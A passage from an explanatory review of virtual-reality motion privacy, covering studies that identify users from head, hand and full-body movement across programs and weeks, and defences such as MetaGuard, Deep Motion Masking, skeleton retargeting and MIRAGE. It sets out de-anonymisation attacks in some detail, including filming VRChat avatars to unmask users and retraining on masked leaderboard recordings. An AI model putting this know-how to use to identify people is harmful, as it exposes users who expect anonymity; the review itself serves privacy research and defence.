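*Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025), by Baldoni and colleagues, used recordings of 60 people who each played two of four commercial games. Accuracy within one game exceeded 90% in some cases but, according to Schach and colleagues, fell to about 30% when the researchers briefly tested a model trained on one game with data from the other. *BehaVR* (2023) also tested identification within and across programs, using 20 programs and more kinds of sensor.

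In their 2025 preprint, Schach and colleagues called the present threat to privacy "moderate at best". In the journal version, Schach, Rack and colleagues (2026) say the risk of unwanted identification is limited but likely to grow rapidly as models generalise better. They consider it an open question whether even an ideal model could use a person's movement profile from one program to identify them in another. One person's movements in two programs often differ more than two people's movements in the same program, and a more complex network didn't appear to solve this.

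### How a low rate can still help an attacker

A method that is right 31% of the time among 17 people would be of little use to an attacker searching a large crowd for one person, especially since the Rank-1 rate falls as the pool grows. It could be more useful to an attacker who starts with a short list of candidates.

Suppose someone believes that an avatar belongs to one of 17 colleagues. With ten minutes of motion from another program, the right colleague would be among the top three matches 56% of the time. That is useful if wrong guesses matter little, as in the leaked-password attack that Ibragimov et al. describe. It would be a poor basis for accusing anybody, since the top match is wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

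A weak match can also strengthen a suspicion that rests on other evidence. Suppose the attacker already thinks, from the avatar's language and hours of activity, that there is a 50% chance it is Ana, and the model then names Ana. If the avatar is Ana, the model names her 30.8% of the time. If it is one of the other 16 people and errors fall evenly, the model names her about 4.3% of the time (69.2% divided by 16). The probability that the avatar is Ana becomes

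0.308 / (0.308 + 0.043) ≈ 0.88

The even spread of errors is an assumption. If Ana happens to move like many other people, the match is worth less.

An attacker with a lot of data may not need to match users between programs. A headset company can receive motion data from every program its customers use, so its gallery could already include the target in the program where the probe was recorded. The 78.5% test resembles this case. The difficulty of matching between programs mainly protects users from outsiders who have recordings from only one program, such as someone who has copied a leaderboard.

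### Virtual classes over eight weeks

The Würzburg experiment does not show how long a person remains recognisable. *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2023) followed 232 students on two university courses about virtual reality. The students met in small groups in a social VR program for eight weekly sessions averaging 27 minutes. They talked, drew in three dimensions and built things with virtual objects. Almost all wore the same model of headset, at home or in another private place.

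The researchers trained random forests, as in the 2020 study of 360-degree videos. In one test, they trained on 80% of every session and tested on the rest, leaving a one-minute gap between the two. The model identified 67.2% of sessions correctly. When they trained on the first six weeks and tested on the last two, accuracy fell to 31.7%. Chance was 0.4%. One minute of training data from the session being tested was more useful than up to 30 minutes from each of the other sessions.

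Some of the features were specific to the session. The feature set from the 2020 study, which had reached 95% accuracy within one sitting, reached only 7.8% between weeks. Accuracy rose to 25.3% when the researchers removed the horizontal positions of the head and hands, and to 27.9% when they also removed the direction in which each was turned. Students stood in almost arbitrary places from one week to the next, so the positions a model had learned in one week were misleading in another. Removing horizontal positions had slightly lowered accuracy in the 2020 study, so a feature can help within one sitting but greatly reduce accuracy on another day.

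Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, returned to these recordings with a stronger method. They kept the 183 students who had attended at least five sessions and supplied at least two hours of motion. They replaced positions with velocities and accelerations, and used a neural network that read 30 seconds at a time. They also estimated how often the model would be right if it had to choose among only 30 students:

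| Training and test data | Test motion per student | Correct among 183 | Correct among 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different weeks | About 5 minutes | 49.2% | 68.2% |
| Different weeks | Two sessions of about 25 minutes | 77.6% | 87.1% |
| Same sessions | About 5 minutes | 71.7% | 87.0% |
| Same sessions | About 5 minutes from each of eight sessions | 100% | 100% |

More motion data and a shorter list of suspects each recovered much of the accuracy lost between weeks. With both, the attack on later weeks was as accurate as one using five minutes of data from a session the model had been trained on. This supports the concern about attackers with plenty of data or few suspects, although the program stayed the same in this test.

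To measure the effect of delay, the researchers trained a model on one week's data and tested it on another's, for all 56 ordered pairs of weeks. They scored the models with multiclass AUC, roughly the probability that a model can tell the right person from one other person chosen at random. Guessing gives 50%, and the measure doesn't depend on the size of the pool. Their fitted estimate was 86.3% for a delay of one week and 74.4% for seven weeks.

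Time may not explain all of this decline. The activities changed from week to week, and one of the two courses met in many different virtual environments. Sessions seven weeks apart could therefore differ in what the students were doing as well as in how they moved. The students also kept the same headset throughout, which may have made them easier to recognise.

For someone building a gallery, the number of days matters more than the length of each recording. In the 2023 analysis, a model trained on one minute from each of four sessions did better than one trained on up to 30 minutes from each of two. Training on several days helps a model rely on what stays the same about a person rather than what changes. When trained on one session, even the stronger method of 2024 identified 20 of the 183 students in other sessions, compared with 79 in the same session.

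### Eight weeks of Beat Saber outside the laboratory

Liebers, Burschik and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Stability of Behavioral Biometrics in Virtual Reality*, kept the task much more constant. They asked 16 people to play one Beat Saber song at one difficulty level, three times a day on at least two days a week, for eight weeks. One participant broke her hand in an unrelated accident, leaving 15. Everyone used a Meta Quest 2 and could play in any safe indoor space.

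The researchers measured the controllers' positions relative to the headset, which removed the player's height from the data, though arm length could still affect the measurements. They summarised each play of the song in 72 numbers and trained a random forest on them. They reported F1 scores, which combine the percentage of plays attributed to a person that are that person's with the percentage of that person's plays that are correctly attributed. A score of 100% means no mistakes.

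For all 15 players, a model trained on the first day of play scored 86% on held-out plays from that day, 71% on the second day of play, 63% on the third and 48% on the fourth. For the eight players who took part on at least eight days, the score fell from 83% on the first day to 27% on the eighth. Guessing among eight people would give about 12.5%.

Retraining recovered much of the loss. On the eighth day, a model trained on the first four days scored 57%, and one trained on the first seven scored 71%.

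These figures come from very little data. The researchers used three plays per person from each day, so the first-day model for eight players was trained on only 24 examples. Scores also varied widely between players, with a standard deviation of 39 points on the eighth day, and one player caused a temporary rise on the sixth day. The study is good evidence that the performance of a model trained on one day's data can deteriorate quickly, but the size of the drop could be very different in a larger group.

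In the model trained on the eight players' first day, three of the five most influential features were measures of head rotation. In the models trained on several days, head rotation never appeared among the top five, while rotation of the right controller always did. Apparently, the way players held their heads helped to distinguish them on the first day but was not a lasting habit.

Practice is another possible cause of the decline. Most players' game scores rose during the study, and one player's head moved noticeably less in later sessions. But Liebers and colleagues found almost no correlation between a player's improvement in the game and the change in how well the model recognised them. With 15 people, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

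Other studies show that an attacker with more data can still identify people on a different day. Rack and colleagues used 27 players' first Half-Life: Alyx sessions as the gallery and took probes from their second sessions. Identification was almost perfect when they used the whole first session and long probes. The system that identified 55,541 Beat Saber players also worked mostly across days.

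There is much less evidence about delays longer than a few months. In an earlier experiment described in the 2023 paper by Miller and colleagues, Robert Miller, Natasha Banerjee and Sean Banerjee combined recordings of people throwing a virtual ball up to 18 months apart. They found that delays of days had no effect, but after seven to 18 months people's throws had changed and accuracy was lower. Miller, Nair and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a model as accurate as the large Beat Saber system would take more than 40 weeks to fall to 90% accuracy in a group of ten. That estimate applies the rate of decline from seven weeks of classes to a different activity and a much longer period, and the researchers advise caution.

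## Deep Motion Masking: hiding identity in head and hand motion

A change of program or a gap of several weeks makes people harder to recognise by their movements, but users can't rely on either to hide their identity. Protection mechanisms alter the motion data before other people receive it. Early ones disguised a few body measurements or lowered the quality of the data. Deep Motion Masking, which Nair and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses neural networks to change the whole movement while keeping the action recognisable.

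### MetaGuard: false body measurements

In *Going Incognito in the Metaverse*, Nair, Munilla-Garrido and Song (2022) presented MetaGuard, an add-on for virtual reality programs modelled on the private-browsing mode of web browsers. It disguises measurements including height, arm span, the distance between the eyes and room size. At the start of each session, it draws a random false value for each measurement and keeps that value until the session ends, so an observer can't average the noise away by watching for longer. It draws new false values for the next session, so observers can't use them to link the two sessions.

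For height, MetaGuard draws a value between 1.496 and 1.826 metres, with values near the true height more likely than distant ones. Suppose a player who is 1.70 metres tall draws 1.62. MetaGuard then multiplies the headset's height above the floor, y, by the ratio of the two:

y′ = y × (1.62 / 1.70)

When the player stands upright, other people see the headset at 1.62 metres. When the player crouches and the headset drops to 0.85 metres, other people see it at 0.81. A headset on the floor stays on the floor. Subtracting eight centimetres at every height would put the head of someone lying down below the floor, which would reveal the offset. The hands move by the same distance as the head, so the player's posture looks the same.

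MetaGuard satisfies differential privacy for each measurement it disguises. Users choose between three settings, which for height correspond to ε values of 5, 3 and 1, with 1 the strongest. In recordings of 30 people, an attacker could estimate everyone's height to within seven centimetres without MetaGuard, but only 44% of people's heights at the strongest setting.

Across all the measurements, the values of ε add up to about 5 at the strongest setting and more than 30 at the weakest. Totals this high guarantee very little privacy, so the case for MetaGuard depends mainly on its test results.

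In the first tests of MetaGuard, Nair and colleagues applied it to existing recordings and repeated the published attacks. Among the 55,541 Beat Saber players, the identification rate fell from 94.3% to 15.6% at the weakest setting and 2.2% at the strongest. Among the 511 people who had watched 360-degree videos, it fell from 95% to 81% and 27% at the same settings.

### Lowering the quality of the data

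A headset could also send less precise data, which would be easier than working out which measurements to disguise. *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification* tested this on its 500 Beat Saber players. The imagined attacker was another user who could only watch, but who had hundreds of recordings of each player. The table shows the most extreme version of each change:

| Change to the data | Most extreme version | Players identified |
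|---|---|---|
| Random noise in every frame | Standard deviation of 5 metres | More than 90% |
| Fewer frames | 1 a second instead of 30 | 100% |
| Rounding | To the nearest metre | 100% |
| Fewer measurements | One number describing the rotation of the left hand | 100% |

With noise of up to two metres, identification accuracy was still 100%. These figures come from pooling the model's predictions over many 30-second clips. Accuracy on single clips fell at the lowest frame rates and when the researchers rounded to the nearest metre, but pooling made up for the loss.

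Unlike MetaGuard's offsets, the noise differed from frame to frame, so much of it cancels out over time. Averaging a coordinate over the 900 frames of a 30-second clip reduces the random error by a factor of 30, the square root of 900, so noise of ten centimetres leaves an error of about three millimetres. Noise or rounding would make the program unusable before it was strong enough to defeat the attacker. The researchers point out that people in a social world could hardly keep a comfortable distance from each other if every avatar moved only once a second.

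An attacker with only a few minutes of each person's motion would probably have done worse. The researchers also tested each change separately, and combining them might protect people better. But the results rule out mild degradation as a defence for people when a lot of their motion data is already available.

### Why hiding measurements is not enough

MetaGuard disguises only the measurements its designers chose, so an attacker can use any others. The neural network that Nair and colleagues built in 2023 showed that motion data contains much more for an attacker to use. It learns its own summaries of the motion, so it can pick up patterns in how a movement unfolds that averages and maximums miss.

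They trained it on 400 recordings from each of 500 players, using 30 seconds of each recording, or more than three hours of motion per player. From one 30-second clip, it named the right player 98.1% of the time. The decision-tree method from the study of 55,541 players managed 71.7% on the same data. The researchers then took away more and more of the motion:

| Motion the network received | Correct from one 30-second clip |
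|---|---|
| Position and rotation of the head and both hands | 98.1% |
| Position and rotation of both hands | 94.8% |
| Rotation of both hands | 93.4% |
| Rotation of the left hand | 92.8% |
| One number giving the size of the left hand's rotation | 84.2% |

The last three rows contain no positions, so they give no direct measure of height or arm span. Because MetaGuard leaves rotations unchanged, a player could appear ten centimetres shorter and still be easy to recognise from the way one hand turns.

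Sending velocities instead of positions has the same weakness. *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification* reports that in 2021 Moore and colleagues cut identification from 89% to 32% in one set of recordings this way. But an attacker can add up a hand's turning speeds over time to recover how its rotation changed, and Rack and colleagues found that velocities and accelerations could make identification more accurate.

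Nair and colleagues concluded that hiding a user's identity requires disguising every number in the motion stream and the relationships between those numbers. Designing a separate disguise for each of 21 numbers is barely feasible, and full-body tracking produces hundreds. They therefore trained a neural network to disguise the motion data.

### The four networks

Deep Motion Masking separates what a person is doing from how that person does it. It uses four networks, which the researchers trained one after another:

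| Network | Task | What the training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Action similarity | Compare two recordings | Telling whether they show the same action |
| User similarity | Compare two recordings | Telling whether they show the same person |
| Anonymiser | Alter a recording | Keeping the action and changing the apparent person |
| Normaliser | Clean up the altered recording | Coming close to the original motion |

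The two similarity networks each convert 30-second recordings into embeddings of 256 numbers and measure the distance between two embeddings. The first network tests whether two recordings show the same action, defined as playing the same Beat Saber level. Its training pairs always came from two different players, so recognising a player didn't help. It classified 99.4% of new pairs correctly. The second network tests whether two recordings come from the same player. Its pairs always came from two different levels, so it had to ignore the action and compare the players. Its accuracy was 92.8%.

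The anonymiser receives a recording and a list of 32 random numbers. The researchers first trained it to copy its input. They then froze the two judges, so that these no longer changed, and trained the anonymiser to satisfy three conditions:

- The altered recording has nearly the same action embedding as the original.
- Two altered recordings of one player have similar user embeddings if they used the same random numbers.
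- Two altered recordings of one player have very different user embeddings if they used different random numbers.

The headset draws the 32 numbers at the start of a session and keeps them until the end. If Ana visits a virtual world on Monday, everyone there sees her move in one consistent style all evening. On Tuesday the headset draws new numbers, and she appears to move like someone else. None of the conditions directly rewards moving away from Ana's real style, but her disguises have to differ greatly from each other, so they can't all stay close to her real style.

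To alter a frame, the anonymiser combines its 21 motion numbers with the 32 random numbers and 64 numbers that summarise roughly the last second of movement. It turns these 117 numbers into 21 new motion numbers for the frame. Because the random numbers stay the same, neighbouring frames change in similar ways and the movement remains smooth. The summary of the last second also allows small changes in timing.

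In tests with new recordings, the action judge classified every altered motion as the same action as the original. The user judge classified 94.7% of pairs as intended, as one person when the random numbers matched and as two people when they differed.

The anonymiser also adds some jitter, because nothing in its training discourages it. The normaliser removes some of this jitter. The researchers trained it to reconstruct original recordings from altered ones without access to the random numbers, which reduced the average squared error to about a tenth. The normaliser can only remove changes that are predictable from the altered recording alone. An attacker could train a similar network to remove the same changes, so removing them does not undo any protection.

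### The min-max objective

In adversarial training, the network that hides identity and the network that looks for it improve in turn. *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition* (2021), by Moon and colleagues, uses this approach for full-body motion. Let x be a recording, a its action and z the person's identity. An anonymiser A turns x into the altered recording A(x), a classifier H guesses the action, and a classifier D guesses the person. The general objective is then

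min over A, max over D: average of [ L_action(H(A(x)), a) − λ × L_identity(D(A(x)), z) ]

Each L is an error score, which is low when the classifier guesses well. The inner step, "max over D", adjusts the identity classifier to maximise the bracket, which minimises the identity error because that error has a minus sign. The outer step, "min over A", adjusts the anonymiser to minimise the bracket, which requires a low action error and a high identity error. The anonymiser should therefore keep actions recognisable while making even the best available identity classifier fail. The number λ sets how much hiding identity counts compared with preserving the action.

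Suppose λ is 1, the action error is 0.2 and the identity error is 0.5, so the bracket is −0.3. Training the anonymiser raises the identity error to 2.0 and the action error to 0.3, which lowers the bracket to −1.7. The identity classifier then trains on the anonymised recordings, which reduces its error to 1.0 and raises the bracket to −0.7. Training alternates between these steps until neither model improves much. Moon and colleagues kept the action classifier fixed throughout so that existing software could still interpret the altered motion.

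Deep Motion Masking carries out only the outer step, training the anonymiser against a frozen network that judges identity. This makes training simpler, but the anonymiser may work less well against attackers who train on anonymised motion.

The researchers tried training the anonymiser against a second network that was simultaneously learning to tell altered motion from real motion. The second network soon made no errors, and the anonymiser stopped improving. They report that a classifier can still distinguish masked recordings from unaltered ones with almost 100% accuracy. An attacker can therefore tell who is using the anonymiser and prepare a separate attack for those people.

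### Running live

An attacker can spend hours analysing a whole recording, but a headset has to alter each frame immediately, without access to later frames. Nair and colleagues therefore designed the anonymiser and the normaliser to use only present and past frames. The system keeps the last 30 frames in memory, about one second of motion, and fills this memory with copies of the first frame when a session begins. For each new frame, it runs the anonymiser, adjusts the result to match the averages and spread of ordinary motion, and runs the normaliser. The live output is the same as if the system had processed the finished recording.

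All this took less than a millisecond per frame, and the two networks are small, with about 355,000 adjustable numbers between them. But the researchers used a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, so it could take longer on a standalone headset.

Like any alteration of the live stream, the mechanism doesn't protect users from the headset's maker. Ibragimov and Ragan (2026), in *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?*, point out that live alteration doesn't suit public leaderboards either, because checking for cheating requires the original motion, and a mechanism that extended a player's reach could give an unfair advantage. They suggest checking the original motion first and then publishing an altered copy.

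### Identification before and after

For the main test, Nair and colleagues chose 1,000 players with 30 to 100 recordings each, who were more typical than the 500 most active players. They used ten recordings from each player as a first session and ten others as a second. The oblivious attackers trained on the original first session, and the adaptive attackers trained on an altered copy of it. Both then had to identify the players from altered recordings of the second session, which were made with new random values for each player. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

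| Attack | Unaltered | MetaGuard, oblivious | MetaGuard, adaptive | Deep Motion Masking, oblivious | Deep Motion Masking, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (2020) | 90.3% | 57.4% | 79.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Gradient-boosted trees (2023) | 91.0% | 67.0% | 84.3% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Neural network (2023) | 96.5% | 81.3% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0.1% |

MetaGuard had almost no effect on the adaptive neural network, which learned to rely on the measurements that MetaGuard doesn't disguise. MetaGuard's earlier result, 2.2% at the strongest setting, came from a pool more than 50 times as large, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the adaptive results show that MetaGuard fails to protect users against an attacker who knows about it.

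Deep Motion Masking reduced identification to below 4% in every case. The masked motion still reveals some identity, since 3.7% is 37 times the rate expected from guessing, but the method hides identity far better than MetaGuard does.

Strangely, the neural network did worse after training on masked data. Nair and colleagues think this is because the anonymiser was trained to fool a network of the same design as the attacker's. The amount of data the attacker had probably matters too. Its network was trained on each player's motion masked with only one set of random numbers, so it could learn the false identity from one session and then fail to recognise the player in another session masked with different numbers. The researchers chose this set-up because they assumed that an attacker could not link a person's sessions by other means, such as an internet address.

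Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed 50 defence papers and found that only five reported results for both kinds of attacker.

### How the altered motion looks to other people

A mechanism could achieve perfect anonymity by replacing everyone's movement with the same animation, so a test must also check whether the anonymized motion is still useful. In an online survey, Nair and colleagues showed participants Beat Saber recordings of four players at a time, all on the same level, and asked which recording, if any, had been modified. Participants could zoom in, change the viewpoint and play the recordings in slow motion.

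Each person saw 12 sets. Three sets included a recording modified by Deep Motion Masking, and another three included one modified by MetaGuard. The other six were checks, of which three included a fully computer-generated recording and three contained only real, unmodified motion. The researchers removed 59 responses that were blank or failed every check, leaving 182 participants. Of these, 149 had played Beat Saber for at least 100 hours.

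Participants picked out the designated recording 18% of the time even when it was unaltered, which suggests that many guessed. They picked out masked recordings only slightly more often, but picked out MetaGuard's recordings almost three times as often as masked ones, a statistically significant difference. Since most participants were experts looking for tampering, ordinary users would probably notice even less.

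However, as Ibragimov and Ragan note, the participants watched protected recordings and didn't use the mechanism themselves. The study shows that the motion looks natural to spectators, but not how people feel when others see an altered version of their gestures, or whether they can shake hands or pass an object to someone whose visible hand is slightly out of place.

Nair and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the size of the errors, masking 1,000 recordings and recalculating the scores. Swing angles changed by four or five degrees on average, and the distance between the cut and the centre of the block changed by about 6.5 centimetres, but scores changed by only 0.7%. Those errors would matter little in a conversation but could be intolerable in remote surgery or competitive gaming. The researchers suggest sending the precise motion to applications like these through a separate, secure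 channel.

Ibragimov and Ragan showed 286 people Beat Saber recordings altered by noise, smoothing or a lower frame rate, which deviated from the originals by an average of 1 to 11 centimetres. How people judged the motion and the privacy risk, and how much they trusted the mechanism, explained their willingness to share the recordings much better than the size of the deviation did. Only three of the 15 earlier papers they compared had included a user study, and two of those studies had 18 and 19 participants.

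### What remains unproven

Deep Motion Masking has no formal guarantee. Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn from the measurements it covers, whereas the evidence for Deep Motion Masking is that three attacks failed against it. Nair and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a guarantee but think the better results justify it, because MetaGuard's guarantee doesn't cover the rotations that identified its users.

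They also trained and tested the system only on Beat Saber, because no other program had nearly enough recordings. In that game, "the same action" is easy to define, because thousands of people play the same level and swing at the same blocks. Free conversation has no equivalent, and an anonymiser trained only on sword strokes might distort a shrug or fail to disguise it. A developer would need many recordings from each new kind of program and a way to label the actions in them. Other researchers have since retested the mechanism alongside protections for gaze, as a later section describes.

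Nair and colleagues also didn't test whether a masked recording still reveals personal attributes such as age or health. They argue that these attributes matter less once nobody can link them to a person, and that hiding identity should hide the attributes too.

The most serious gap is that no attacker in the main test was trained on many masked versions of the same player's recordings. An attacker could create this training data, because the researchers published their code and many players' original recordings are on a public leaderboard under their usernames. The attacker could pass those recordings through the anonymiser thousands of times with different random numbers, then train a network to find whatever stays the same about each player. This doesn't require linking anyone's masked sessions, so the researchers' assumption wouldn't rule it out.

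Results from a different mechanism suggest that training on altered recordings can greatly improve identification. In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) altered full-body recordings of 40 people. A network trained on the original recordings identified the person in 10.4% of the altered clips, while the same kind of network trained on altered recordings identified 43.4%. The increase might be smaller for Deep Motion Masking, which is harder to learn because, unlike the mechanism in *MIRAGE*, it uses random numbers.

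## Full-body skeletons: recognising avatars and anonymising their movement

The full-body skeletons that Carr and colleagues altered contain much more than the head and hand movements an ordinary headset records. The Kinect v2, a depth camera, estimates three coordinates for each of 25 joints, so ten seconds at 30 frames a second produce 22,500 numbers. Anyone who has these numbers can calculate limb lengths, such as the distance from hip to knee for the thigh, and follow the legs and trunk, which an ordinary headset doesn't track. *A Review of Motion Data Privacy in Virtual Reality*, by Xu, Wang and Lu, lists a model that used body and finger movements to identify all 34 people in its dataset within 150 seconds.

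Long before headsets were common, researchers knew that the movement of people's joints could identify them. *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait* (Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues, 2022) describes how psychologists in the 1970s showed people films that reduced a walker to a few moving dots at the head and main joints. Viewers could still recognise their friends. Computer scientists later automated gait recognition, mostly using video, and it is now used for surveillance alongside face recognition.

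### Recognising people behind VRChat avatars

An attacker who has no headset data can try to identify a user from video of their avatar. *De-Anonymizing Avatars in Virtual Reality* (Meng, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) tests this in VRChat, a social program whose users often appear as cartoon or fantasy characters. In the paper's attack, AvatarHunter, the attacker first collects videos of targets recorded while they were using names the attacker knew. The attacker later films an unknown avatar walking and compares the footage with those videos. Neither step requires the target's permission, and the attacker's own avatar can be invisible.

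The main difficulty is that a video shows the avatar's body as well as the user's movement. The researchers first cut the avatar out of the background, leaving only its silhouette. They then tried GaitSet, an existing neural network for recognising people by their walk. When three volunteers each used three avatars, GaitSet grouped the videos by avatar rather than by volunteer. It had been trained on videos of real people, whose body shape is a reliable clue to who they are.

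Meng and colleagues therefore made training videos in which body shape was no longer a clue. They took 136 recordings of 29 people walking from a public collection and used Unity, a program for building games, to apply them to 69 avatars of different shapes. Eight virtual cameras filmed the results. The same person's walk appeared on tall, short, thin and fat bodies, so a network had to learn what stayed the same across them to recognise the walker.

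For the main test, ten volunteers wore a Meta Quest 2 headset and walked ten times in VRChat with each of ten avatars. Four cameras filmed them from the front, back and sides. For each volunteer and avatar, three walks served as reference examples and the other seven were used for testing. From one second of video per camera, AvatarHunter identified the right volunteer 92.1% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

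The researchers then removed each avatar from the gallery in turn, so that the attacker had never filmed anyone using it. Accuracy fell to 66.9%, still more than twice GaitSet's 29.7%. Only the avatar was new in this test, which Meng and colleagues call open-world, and every probe still came from one of the ten volunteers. The attacker also had to rebuild the new avatar in Unity and retrain the network, which took about eight hours.

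The volunteers' legs probably did little to identify them, because a Quest 2 doesn't track legs and the program has to generate their movements. AvatarHunter must have relied mainly on what the headset and controllers recorded, such as how people held their heads and swung their arms. It was also more than 87% accurate with familiar avatars after a third of a second, which is less than a full step, so posture may have mattered as much as the rhythm of the walk.

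One camera in front of the avatar was enough for 72.9% accuracy with familiar avatars, so a single bystander could carry out a weaker version of the attack. However, the test had only ten candidates, and all the avatars had human shapes. The researchers also chose the gallery walks and the probes at random from the same set of recordings, so the test doesn't show whether the attack would still work weeks later.

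Meng and colleagues simulated full-body tracking by applying motion-capture recordings of ten other people to avatars. Accuracy with new avatars rose to 78%, which they attribute to the larger number of tracked points. But accuracy with familiar avatars was 85%, lower than in VRChat. The people and their ways of walking differed between the two tests, so the comparison is weak evidence of the effect of tracking more joints.

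They used the same simulation to test a defence that adds random noise to the rotation of the avatar's joints. A little noise made the attack more accurate. The strongest noise they considered unobtrusive lowered accuracy to 58% with familiar avatars and 50% with new ones, still at least five times the rate expected from guessing, even though the attacker did not know about the defence. They judged how noticeable the noise was from a similarity score and sample images, without surveying viewers. To avoid disturbing the user, the defence leaves the head and hands unchanged, so it would do little for someone with an ordinary headset, which tracks nothing else.

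### Why correlated joints make identity hard to remove

Hanisch and colleagues looked for the part of a walk that identifies the walker. They used laboratory recordings of 57 people, who wore reflective markers all over their bodies and contributed 20 strides each. The researchers removed or simplified one aspect of the data at a time. They retrained the recogniser after each change, so the results apply to an adaptive attacker:

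| What the recogniser received | Walkers identified |
|---|---|
| Everything except the legs | 97% |
| Only the legs | 100% |
| Only the head | Less than 60% |
| 10 frames per stride instead of 100 | No measurable loss |
| The first pose of the stride, with no movement | 94% |
| The average pose of the stride, with no movement | 91% |

Guessing would identify fewer than 2% of the walkers. The legs alone were enough for identification, but removing them made almost no difference because the rest of the body carried much of the same information. The positions of the joints are strongly correlated because bones have fixed lengths, joints bend only so far, and a person who takes a long step also moves the hips and arms to keep balance.

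These correlations help an attacker undo changes to the data. If an anonymiser deletes the knee from a skeleton, the attacker still has the hip and the ankle. If the attacker also knows the lengths of the thigh and shin, the knee must lie on a circle around the line from hip to ankle, and only a small part of that circle is plausible because knees bend forwards. Noise added separately to each joint has a similar weakness, because an attacker can look for the smooth, physically possible movement that best fits the noisy points.

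A protection mechanism therefore has to change many joints together, but this can easily ruin the movement. Hanisch and colleagues asked 22 people to rate how natural the altered walks looked. The walks that looked as natural as the originals were just as easy to identify. The only single change that reduced identification to chance kept only the last digit or so of each coordinate, and the result could not be used to animate an avatar.

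The experiment made identification fairly easy, because the markers were very precise and the researchers had no recordings from separate sessions. A headset user moving around at home weeks later would be harder to recognise. But the finding about correlations concerns the structure of the body, so it should hold in less controlled settings too. *Building and Evaluating Anonymizations for Human Motions*, a doctoral dissertation by Hanisch (2026), also concludes that people remain identifiable by their gait even after changes that severely reduce the usefulness of the data.

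### Moving an action onto another skeleton

Changing avatars already transfers a person's actions to another body, but AvatarHunter still identified two-thirds of the probes. Motion retargeting for privacy aims to be more thorough. It transfers an action to a different skeleton, called the dummy, and aims to remove the original person's style of movement as well as their proportions.

Carr, Xu and Lu (2024), in *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization*, introduced a method of this kind called PMR. Carr, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-centric Deep Motion Retargeting for Anonymization of Skeleton-Based Motion Visualization*, is the conference version. Suppose Ana is waving and the dummy is a recording of Ben jumping. PMR uses three neural networks to produce a recording of Ben waving:

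- The motion encoder turns Ana's recording into an embedding of the action.
- The privacy encoder turns Ben's recording into an embedding of his body and his way of moving.
- The decoder combines the two embeddings into a new skeleton recording.

The method only works if Ana's action embedding contains nothing about Ana. To encourage this, the researchers trained two classifiers alongside the encoders, one to identify the action and the other to identify the person. They trained the motion encoder to produce output that reveals the action but not the person, and the privacy encoder to do the opposite. This is the min-max contest described earlier, applied to embeddings instead of finished recordings. Another network learns to distinguish generated skeletons from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic movement.

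The researchers first trained the encoders and decoder to reconstruct single recordings. They then trained them on recordings of pairs of people who had each performed the same two actions in front of the same camera, which gave the system examples of how different bodies perform the same action.

Retargeting replaces the limb lengths completely, which is a clear advantage over adding noise. But it needs a recording of another person to serve as the dummy. The action encoder can still let some of the original person's style through, and it can also lose details that distinguish one action from another.

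### Small corrections to each frame

The alternative is to keep the original skeleton and move its joints slightly. Moon and colleagues did this in *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition*. In the simpler of their two designs, a small neural network takes the joint positions in one frame, x, and computes a correction for them:

altered frame = x + correction(x)

The network handles each frame separately. Its training follows the min-max objective and also penalises large displacements of the joints.

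The researchers trained the anonymiser to make a gender classifier as uncertain as possible, rather than always wrong. If the classifier were always wrong, an attacker could recover the correct gender by reversing its prediction.

Moon and colleagues tested identification on NTU RGB+D 60, a dataset of 40 people performing 60 kinds of action in front of Kinect v2 cameras. Before protection, standard recognisers identified the right person about 80% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. The corrections greatly reduced this accuracy and had little effect on action recognition. However, they used recognisers trained on unaltered skeletons, so they tested only an oblivious attacker.

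### MIRAGE and attackers retrained on its output

MIRAGE, which Carr and colleagues designed, extends this approach. It also adds a correction to each incoming frame, but computes it from all the frames so far, which lets it respond to how a person moves as well as to a single pose. Because it needs neither future frames nor a dummy, it can alter a live stream.

The researchers compared it with the earlier methods on the same 40 people. They trained Moon and colleagues' anonymiser themselves, with some changes to fit their test. They also included two of their other retargeting systems, DMR, which is the basic method without PMR's privacy training, and DisentangledTMR, a newer system built from transformers.

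For the first two columns below, the researchers retrained the recognisers on each method's output. The first column therefore represents an adaptive attacker, and the second a company willing to retrain its software to use the altered data. The last column shows the results if the company keeps software trained on ordinary skeletons.

| Method | Person identified, retrained | Action recognised, retrained | Action recognised, existing software |
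|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.4% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Moon and colleagues | 69.4% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| MIRAGE | 43.4% | 83.9% | 37.0% |
| DMR | 38.1% | 43.1% | 5.0% |
| PMR | 24.2% | 19.9% | 2.4% |
| DisentangledTMR | 12.2% | 55.4% | 75.8% |
| Guessing | 2.5% | About 2% | About 2% |

Against an adaptive attacker, Moon and colleagues' method lowered identification by only six percentage points. MIRAGE lowered it by 32 points and kept most of the actions recognisable after retraining. Part of the difference may come from MIRAGE's larger corrections. It moved each joint by about 21 centimetres on average, while the older method moved each by about nine, so the comparison doesn't show how much the use of past frames helped.

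With MIRAGE applied, people can still be identified far more often than by chance. Another attacker, trained for longer and tuned for identification, was correct on 49.3% of clips. Carr and colleagues say their method reduces identity leakage but doesn't anonymise movement.

The average also hides large differences between people. With recognisers trained on ordinary skeletons, the median person was identified in at most 2.2% of altered clips, while the most exposed person was identified in up to 43.9%. The same two people were the most exposed under seven of the 12 recognisers. Someone with unusual proportions or an unusual way of moving may therefore get much less protection than average.

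MIRAGE did better in some larger groups. Among 100 people in another Kinect collection, ETRI-Activity3D, a retrained attacker identified 17.8% with MIRAGE and 45.6% without protection. Among 106 people in an extended version of the NTU collection, the figures were 36.5% and 67.6%. Each test used a single training run.

### What retargeting gains and loses

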